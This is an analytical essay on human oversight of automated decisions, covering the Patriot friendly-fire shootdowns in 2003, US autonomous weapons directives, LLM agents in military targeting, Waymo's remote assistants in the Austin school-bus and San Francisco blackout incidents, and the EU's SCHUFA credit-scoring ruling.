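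Hawley objects mainly that automatic mode is "all-or-none". The crew can halt a shot but has few ways to influence how the computer reaches a decision to fire. The engineers adapted this mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s that was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and far more crowded airspace, where misidentification is more likely. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

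This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for crews to manage each engagement by hand. According to the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, computers directed the batteries' fire early in the air war, with no soldiers involved in the decision. Units later switched to a manual mode, but Hawley recalls that the Army came out of the war with great confidence in automatic mode and planned to keep using it.

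### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight towards them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

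The crew lacked several pieces of information that could have saved the aircraft. The system's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

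The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In semi-automatic mode, the aircraft would therefore probably have survived if the crew had done nothing, whereas in automatic mode the system would have fired anyway.

The British summary does not state which mode the battery was in. It describes the battery as operating "autonomously", but this means apart from its headquarters. Class slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) record an early belief that the 2003 shootdowns happened in automatic mode. The inquiry's wording suggests otherwise, since it says that the crew "launched the missile" and considers what would have happened if they had "delayed firing". Hawley writes that the batteries in the second shootdown were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which suggests that crews could choose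 a mode for each type of threat, and the Tornado had appeared as a different type. It seems more likely that a person authorised this shot.

If so, the system could not fire without the crew's approval, and the crew gave it because of what the display showed. US investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

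### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were over central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the events from a summary released by US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery reported an Iraqi missile, and the command centre also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected what it took for a missile heading towards it. Each report made the others more convincing, and operators at all three sites grew "increasingly confident" that they were watching the same hostile missile.

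The command centre then ordered the second battery "to launch status", in the official wording quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Two missiles were fired, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets. The summary said that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status but gave no details.

In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

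His order therefore determined that the system would fire, although he had not decided to fire. If he had said nothing, or told the batteries to stay on standby, no missiles would have launched. He had the authority to judge and perhaps enough time, but he did not know what his order would do. The extra gate might have worked if the step that released the missiles had been labelled as permission to fire.

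The accounts differ about what was on the screens. Central Command said operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says radar interference produced a false track that matched no real object, and the interceptor, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, found the F/A-18 instead. He also reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missiles in flight, a criticism Hawley considers hindsight. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, so apparently nobody acted on the recommendation.

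### Why the crews trusted the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The Board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for airspace with so many friendly aircraft.

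The ratio matters because even a very reliable classifier produces many false alarms when real targets are rare. The Board estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. If, for illustration, there were three million and the computer misclassified an aircraft as a missile once in every million, it would raise three false alarms and nine correct ones, so a quarter of its alarms would be false. The actual share was similar, since by Hawley's count two of the eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft.

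Hawley blames the Army for much of the misplaced trust. After 1991 it reduced its crews' experience and training, even though it relied more on automation. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and crews learned to trust the system without question. Long periods in which the system worked properly then made them less likely to check it.

Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong. Hawley is recounting an argument he lost at the time, so it is reasonable to allow for some hindsight. But the British inquiry separately criticised the training for teaching crews to react quickly and trust the system, and for paying too little attention to false alarms.

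He argues more generally that supervising an automated weapon is harder than operating one by hand. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who handles every track already knows what is in the sky when she has to make a decision. A supervisor has less to do but more indicators to watch, and people are bad at staying alert for hours while nothing happens. When an alarm comes, she has one minute to work out the situation and decide whether the computer has misread it.

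The supervisor also gets less practice, so her skills fade. Simulators only partly help, because the rare, extreme situations in which she would need to intervene are the hardest to train for. Supervisors therefore need more training than operators, but the Army gave them less. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

The Patriot case supports Liu's claim better than Sheridan's robots do. A halt order in automatic mode is binding, so the system's design lets the crew determine what it does. But a crew that has a minute to act, little outside information and instructions to trust the display will seldom give that order.

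### Why a battery might need to fire by itself

The Defense Science Board proposed giving operators more control. The Air Force, which had authority over Patriot units in Iraq, went further. After the second shootdown, it barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically authorised the shot. Hawley says that this took Patriot out of combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a request to fire can be answered. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot defended, so the restriction was never tested against one.

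The MIT slides give flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. In that time, the battery has to detect and classify the missile, decide whether to fire, and leave the interceptor time to reach it. If many missiles arrive together, the crew has to do this for all of them at once. Even Hawley thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against such an attack, and he warns that operators who distrust the system and keep interfering could be overwhelmed. The argument resembles Inagaki and Sheridan's case for automatic braking.

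Human approval also doesn't guarantee a correct target. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, attributed about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. These figures show that human approval can fail often, but not that a machine would have done better in the same places.

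Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, expect speed to push people out of combat decisions altogether. If both sides have automated weapons, the side that pauses for a person to think gives the other an advantage. They predict humans will first become supervisors and then "killswitch operators", unless a treaty prevents it.

They also describe a way to use human judgment before the shooting starts. On US Navy ships with the Aegis combat system, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the coming mission and prepares packages of semi-automatic and automatic behaviour, which the captain can activate. Like the force threshold on SUPERMAN's arm, these choices determine what the machine does later. The board has time to think, but it can plan only for situations it foresees, and it might not foresee a Tornado with a dead transponder.

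### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's rules for such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) sets out its three categories:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets itself while an operator watches and can intervene.
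- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator".

Patriot's semi-automatic mode fits the directive's first category, and its automatic mode fits the second. The directive therefore distinguishes requiring human approval from allowing a human veto more clearly than the phrase "human in the loop" does.

The line is less clear for groups of targets. The directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a group an operator may select. Just Security considers a case in which a swarm of drones is sent after such a formation, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking what the operator selected.

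A weapon's category can also depend on how an army uses it. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Some weapons are semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy require an operator's approval. Liu's objection to approval workflows applies to these weapons.

In every category, the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who authorise or operate a weapon must follow the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, adds that they must use "appropriate care". The directive does not require a person to control the weapon constantly, and its definition of an autonomous weapon allows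 for one that nobody supervises after activation. Nobody has formally defined the appropriate level of judgment. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon's surroundings and task.

That flexibility is reasonable, since a rule strict enough for a drone over a city might disable a defence against ballistic missiles. But a vague standard is easy to meet. Patriot was already subject to a requirement for "positive human control", which in Hawley's experience could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the control station. He cites an older, much more exact US statute on strategic missile defence, which barred funding for certain systems that could start lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision". That wording makes human approval a condition of firing.

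The Pentagon last updated the directive in January 2023, and President Trump ordered another rewrite on 5 June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The order set a 90-day deadline and called for yearly reviews (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego's questions to the Pentagon included how the new version would prevent friendly fire (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, and as of early December it was unclear whether the Pentagon had issued a new text.

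### Judgment before the final decision

The directive's categories depend on who selects the target. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that a person may formally select the target after software has already done most of the judging. The "kill chain" is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Davidovic is concerned with one early step, data fusion, which combines drone video, intercepted messages, patrol reports and other sources into a single picture.

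Davidovic considers AI agents built on large language models. A commander could tell such an agent in ordinary language to find which of several trucks holds a hostage. The agent would plan the search, direct sensors, decide which conflicting reports to rely on and determine when it had enough evidence to consult a human. Unlike older systems, which followed goals and thresholds that people had set in advance, an agent sets its own intermediate goals and can revise them using its memory of earlier missions. Davidovic argues that the qualities that make agents useful here also move the important judgments away from people.

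Her minimum standard is that human judgment must form part of the explanation of why one target was hit and another was not. She considers three objections:

1. People exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that humans need not decide every step, but she thinks that an agent which keeps reinterpreting its instructions puts too much distance between the designers' intentions and a particular strike.
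2. People could supervise the agent as it works. She replies that it handles too much material too quickly, so the supervisor would need another AI tool, which would do its own interpreting.
3. A person still makes the final decision to strike. She compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake.

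The prosecutor comparison is persuasive, but a prosecutor who refuses to sign still prevents the charge, just as a commander who refuses prevents the strike. Davidovic grants that the human may be a necessary cause of the outcome but says that this isn't enough. Her objection is therefore to the information the person has to judge from. How serious that objection is depends on whether the person can go back to the original evidence, as a prosecutor can by asking about an alibi, and has time to do so.

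The Tornado shootdown shows that this problem is older than language models. The Patriot crew made their decision based on a symbol, and people far from Kuwait had written the criteria for assigning it. But the British inquiry could examine those criteria and conclude that they were too broad. It would be harder to reconstruct why an AI agent trusted one sensor over another in a particular case.

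Davidovic's argument mostly concerns possible future systems. She says it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents, and she does not test her claim that real-time supervision is impossible. Even so, critics warned at a September hearing in Washington that AI targeting may outpace human checks, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

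She considers a ban on these uses unrealistic. She recommends that governments stop treating a final human sign-off as a central safeguard, test the agents more thoroughly, and keep parts of the controlling software in a form that no language model interprets. For example, a fixed rule in that software could require an analyst to look at a conflicting report before the agent could discard it while selecting evidence.

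## Waymo's remote assistants

Unlike a Patriot crew, which watches its display throughout a shift in case the system makes a mistake, the people who help Waymo's driverless taxis attend to a car only when its software sends them a question. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, calls these people remote assistants and says they advise its cars. In San Francisco in December 2025, cars blocked streets while they waited for that advice. In Austin about three weeks later, a car drove past a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it a wrong answer.

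### Advising a car and driving it

J3016, a standard vocabulary for automated driving published by the engineering body SAE International, defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle. In remote driving, the person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle.

Signal delay makes remote driving risky, just as it hampered the operators of Sheridan's robot arms. Remote assistance is closer to Sheridan's supervisory control, but his operator could step in at any time, whereas a Waymo assistant can influence the car only after the car's software requests help.

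In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff worked, and they described different mixtures of advice and control. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, said its staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck, and that the truck follows a suggestion "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely". At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, assistants can approve a manoeuvre outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, but the software may still reject or delay it. As a last resort, Tesla lets its operators take over a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph, so that a stranded car does not have to wait for someone to reach it.

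Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving. It has one tool that comes close to remote driving, for a car that has stopped in the outer lane of a fast road. A specially trained assistant could prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used this tool outside training.

### How a car asks for help

A Waymo car's software sends a request to a remote assistant when it encounters an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with traffic cones in an unusual pattern, where the software sends a request asking which lane the cones are meant to close. The request goes to an available assistant whom Waymo has certified for that kind of question.

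The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see what happened a moment earlier. Depending on the request, the assistant may answer a factual question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or draw a path for the software to evaluate. Some requests don't involve driving, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty.

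The car keeps working on the problem while it waits for an assistant. Waymo's letter to Markey states that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. When the assistant does answer, it takes seconds on average, including the time to look at the scene. The software can then reject the answer. In one of Waymo's videos, an assistant proposes a path around an obstruction, but the car waits before taking it because a cyclist is about to ride into its way. If the connection fails, the car looks for somewhere safe to pull over.

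Assistants are too slow to prevent a collision, and Waymo doesn't use them for that. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car braked without human help, and she reported minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote assistant then called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb.

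Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a remote assistant's input as advice that the system "can decide to use or reject", so on this account the input informs the car's decisions rather than determining them. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that its assistants are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. In the strict sense of the phrase, the car must also be unable to proceed without the answer.

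However, the software can reject advice only if it has evidence against it. In Waymo's video, the car's sensors had detected the cyclist, so the software could compare the proposed path with what was on the road. When the software requests help because its sensor data is inconclusive, it may have little evidence for rejecting a wrong answer.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the hinged signs on the side of the bus. Texas law required drivers to stop. The road had two through-lanes in each direction, with no barrier between opposing traffic, and the morning was clear and dry.

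NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed:

1. A Waymo car with nobody inside approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
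4. Another vehicle passed in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

Six vehicles passed the bus in total, five of them with human drivers. Nobody crashed.

The assistant's "No" allowed the car to go because it answered a question of fact and removed the car's reason for staying where it was. A person who presses "cancel" in the bill-paying app, by contrast, rejects an action. The wording of a system's question can therefore decide whether a "no" stops the system or lets it proceed.

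The sequence of events strongly suggests that the assistant's answer determined what the car did. The car stopped correctly, waited while other vehicles went by, and moved after the assistant replied. Some doubt remains because Waymo's cars had previously driven off too early by themselves. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and set off again before its signals were off. Waymo updated the software in November to correct this, but if the fault persisted, the car might have left even after a "Yes". The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

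Waymo defines its remote assistants' input as advice, which is accurate in that the software can reject it. But if the answer was decisive, the car treated that advice as binding. Whether human input informs or determines a particular action therefore depends on what the software does with it on that occasion. An assistant's mistake may only cause a detour, as with a lane closure, but it can also send a car past a school bus while children are crossing the road.

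A cross-check would have made the answer advisory in practice. Suppose, for illustration, that the car's own cameras put the chance of active signals at 80 per cent, and that assistants answer such questions wrongly once in a hundred times. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.04

The answer is strong evidence, because it reduces the chance that the bus is loading children from 80 per cent to 4. But a 4 per cent chance of passing the bus illegally is still high when the car could wait for it to leave. Software that combined the answer with its own estimate could keep the car stopped and ask a second assistant. If that assistant also said "No", and the two made mistakes independently, the chance would fall to about one in 2,450. In reality both would be looking at the same video, so a poor view could mislead both and the true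 figure would be higher.

Whether this check would have worked in Austin depends on how confident the car's software was, which the NTSB has not published. If the software had put the chance at 5 per cent, the assistant's "No" would have reduced it to about one in 1,900, and the car might reasonably have driven on. A simpler rule, which needs no such calculation, would keep the car stationary until it had detected the arms folding or the bus driving away. This would sometimes leave a taxi waiting behind a parked bus with its lights off, but the delay would only be a matter of minutes.

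It is also unclear how well the assistant could judge the scene. In principle she could watch live video and rewind it, and someone with time to do so should have been able to recognise flashing lights and two extended arms. But Waymo measures assistants on speed as well as accuracy, and the NTSB has not said what she saw or how long she looked. Signal delay seems an unlikely explanation, because the arms were out both when the car stopped and when it left, and Waymo puts the median delay between its cars and its American centres at about 150 milliseconds each way.

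### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes the software also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked during smaller power cuts.

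For the first few hours they worked again, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and assistants fell behind. Waymo (2026) wrote in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the taxi service, that its cars "wait until their requests are addressed". Some therefore waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo had started returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5:55 p.m. it suspended its service and sped up parking or recalling the cars.

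In its letter to Markey, sent less than three weeks after the filing, Waymo emphasises that cars keep making their own decisions while they wait. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the letter covers requests in general and the filing covers dark traffic lights. But if a car will not cross until a remote assistant answers, the crossing depends on the assistant's confirmation. The assistant is then in the loop in the strict sense, at least for that crossing, even though the job description says that assistants only give advice.

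Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96 per cent of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that the count of stops includes those with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, so it does not measure how often a crossing went wrong. Staff or emergency workers had to move the rest of the cars by hand, in at least 63 cases according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, though some of those cars had already parked out of the way.

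The backlog arose because the cars all needed help at the same time. Two months later, Waymo reported having roughly 70 assistants on duty. If each request took 30 seconds and the assistants had no other city to look after, they could answer 140 requests a minute. If all 829 cars requested help at the same moment, the last would wait almost six minutes, and it might need help again at the next dark traffic light. A staffing level that produces answers in seconds on a normal day can be far too low when one event causes the whole fleet to need help.

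Waiting had serious consequences. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. In seven incidents, cars obstructed public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

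Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times. One city staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold, so both the city and the cars were waiting for Waymo's staff. SFMTA cautions that the harm caused by the stalled cars is hard to separate from the harm caused by the power cut. It also thinks its count is too low, because its workers prioritized helping people over filling in reports.

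Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. He seems right about the immediate cause, since more assistants or an earlier suspension would have shortened the queue. But Waymo had also chosen to have its cars ask for confirmation and wait for it, so the shortage of assistants left cars blocking streets.

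Waymo has since changed its software and procedures. It can now mark part of a city as having a blackout, so cars there treat dark traffic lights as part of the outage and send fewer requests. A sudden rise in questions about dark lights also alerts staff so they can respond earlier. Marking blackouts keeps cars moving by removing some human checks. Waymo has published no figures on how many mistakes those checks used to catch, so outsiders can't tell how much removing them reduced safety.

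In Austin, the safest thing the car could do was stay still, because it had already stopped for the bus and would soon be able to leave. In San Francisco, the stationary car was a hazard to anyone who needed the ambulance behind it. Liu's principle that a machine should be unable to act until a human permits it rests on the assumption that doing nothing is harmless, which is false when a car is blocking a road.

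Waymo's remote assistants can't drive its cars, so a stuck car has to wait for someone to reach it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a car that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer got in and drove it away. At a San Francisco hearing in March, Waymo agreed with city officials that companies rely too much on emergency workers to move their cars. Tesla's low-speed remote driving is one way to address this problem, but it gives a distant person direct control of a car on a public road.

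### The Senate inquiry

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven companies' answers, was the first detailed public comparison of their remote staff. Waymo gave more figures than most. It had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. About half of the assistants worked in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Only those in the United States handled the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions and talking to the police.

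Markey criticises Waymo because it is the only one of the seven companies with assistants abroad, and because those assistants need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them in local road rules and retrains all assistants every six months. Knowing the rules matters for a question about a school bus, but the assistant who gave the wrong answer in the Austin case was in Michigan, so moving every job to the United States would not have prevented that mistake.

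The companies' typical signal delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds each way, and no federal standard sets a limit. Waymo's figure was 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for the Philippines. Markey regards the difference as a danger, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. The evidence that delay is dangerous is weaker for remote assistance. An extra fifth of a second on the round trip matters little when an answer takes several seconds anyway, provided that the car checks whether the scene has changed before it acts.

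All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help from a human. Markey had also asked what proportion of these sessions changed a vehicle's driving plan, and Waymo withheld this as a trade secret. Waymo argued that people can learn little about its cars from the raw number of requests, since the software resolves most of them before anyone answers. That is a fair point about the raw number, but the proportion Markey asked for would help to show how often a different answer would have changed the result. Without it, the public has to rely on Waymo's claim that its assistants have a limited, supporting role.

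The companies all assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but he concludes that the Austin incident "casts doubt on this claim". One case can't show how often cars reject bad advice, and Waymo says it tests this ability in every software release. An independent audit in 2025 found that Waymo's programme followed the industry's guidelines for remote assistance. But the audit checked whether assistants were advising or driving, and a wrong answer to a factual question still counts as advice.

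### What the authorities have done

The school-bus problem was several months old when the assistant in Michigan answered "No". NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus that was letting children off. Waymo updated its software on 17 November and filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Austin's school district, which counted at least 19 violations, asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could show that they obeyed the law. Waymo refused (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*).

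Violations continued after the update. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the update. NHTSA kept the total confidential. Waymo responded that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). A recall query can lead to another recall, but it is not a finding of fault.

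The right fix depends on how many of the later incidents involved a remote assistant. If cars are still misreading buses by themselves, Waymo needs better perception software. If assistants are giving wrong answers, better perception will help only if the software can also overrule them.

The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents separately and intends to issue safety recommendations. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and noted that the board's recommendations are not binding. He wants regulators to consider something like the penalty points that human drivers collect, so that repeated violations would force a company to suspend operations. He roughly estimated that Waymo's record of passing school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Waymo had claimed in December that its updated cars did better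 than humans.

Markey has said he will introduce a bill to set standards for where remote assistants work, what qualifications they need, how much signal delay is acceptable and what companies must report. San Francisco can't regulate driverless taxis itself, so it has asked California to make their operators prepare emergency plans that grow with their fleets. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the city's hearing on the power cut, contrasted the 50 minutes a dispatcher had spent on the phone with the 30 seconds that state law requires. He said Waymo needed more staff and a way to bring in many more during an emergency.

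## Credit scores and the European rule on automated decisions

A Waymo assistant advises a machine, which decides what to do. Consumer lending usually reverses these roles. A computer scores the applicant, and a bank decides whether to lend. European law protects applicants more strongly when a machine decides alone, so lenders and credit agencies have a reason to insist that a human made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that a credit score can itself be the decision, even though the agency that calculates it does not make loans.

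### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

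Human involvement before a decision can therefore take it outside Article 22 altogether. Human review afterwards is a safeguard only for applicants who ask for it, and the refusal stands for those who don't.

The word "solely" left a loophole. Article 22 applies if a bank's computer refuses loans and sends the letters itself. If the bank then hires someone to click "confirm" on each refusal, the article, read literally, no longer applies, because a human took part. The applicants lose their protection even though they get the same letters as before.

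European data protection regulators partly closed this loophole with guidelines finished in 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the right to an explanation, summarises them as requiring that the human's part be more than symbolic and that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision. The clerk who clicks "confirm" controls whether the decision goes ahead, but the guidelines also require the capacity to judge it, which Baum and Laux treat as a separate matter.

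The guidelines did not settle what happens when one company does the calculating and another does the signing.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely a person is to repay, and gives lenders the estimate as a number. In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her.

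OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors it had used and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

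The CJEU found that three conditions had to hold, and that all of them did:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's computers produced the score, so the parties did not dispute this.
3. It must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a low score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases".

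The CJEU concluded that where a score "plays a determining role" in granting credit, establishing that score is itself a decision under Article 22.

The judges were worried that splitting the work between the two companies would let both avoid the rule. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation under the rules on automated decisions because it had not decided anything. The bank might owe her one, but generally couldn't give it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

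The bank remained free to lend to someone with a low score. The bank's approval was a gate for the loan, in the causal terms used for the bill-paying app, and the CJEU didn't find otherwise. The court looked at a smaller process, the calculation of the score, which has no human in it. A bank employee can therefore be in the loop for the loan but not for the score.

The judgment also relies on what banks usually do, whereas Liu's two conditions concern what a system is able to do. Looking at usual practice has an advantage, because a freedom that nobody uses doesn't help an applicant. But the refusal rate alone can't show how many decisions the score changed. Suppose two banks each refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, which counts as "almost all cases" at both. If staff working only from payslips and bank statements would have refused 90 of those 100 applicants at the first bank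 and 40 at the second, the score accounts for seven refusals at the first and 57 at the second.

This may not matter much to OQ, who had good reason to want to know why a score had counted against her even if the bank would have turned her down anyway. The test is harder for the agency, because the same score could be a decision or mere preparation depending on whether the bank that receives it follows it. The CJEU also gave no threshold for when a bank draws "strongly" on a score.

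Because Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, SCHUFA's scoring is unlawful where it plays this role unless an exception applies. German law has a provision on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was enough to create an exception, since it regulates how companies use a score and not how an agency produces one. The CJEU left that question to the German judges.

A second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned what explanation a person is owed. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Handing over a formula would not be enough. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the regulator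 or the court, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

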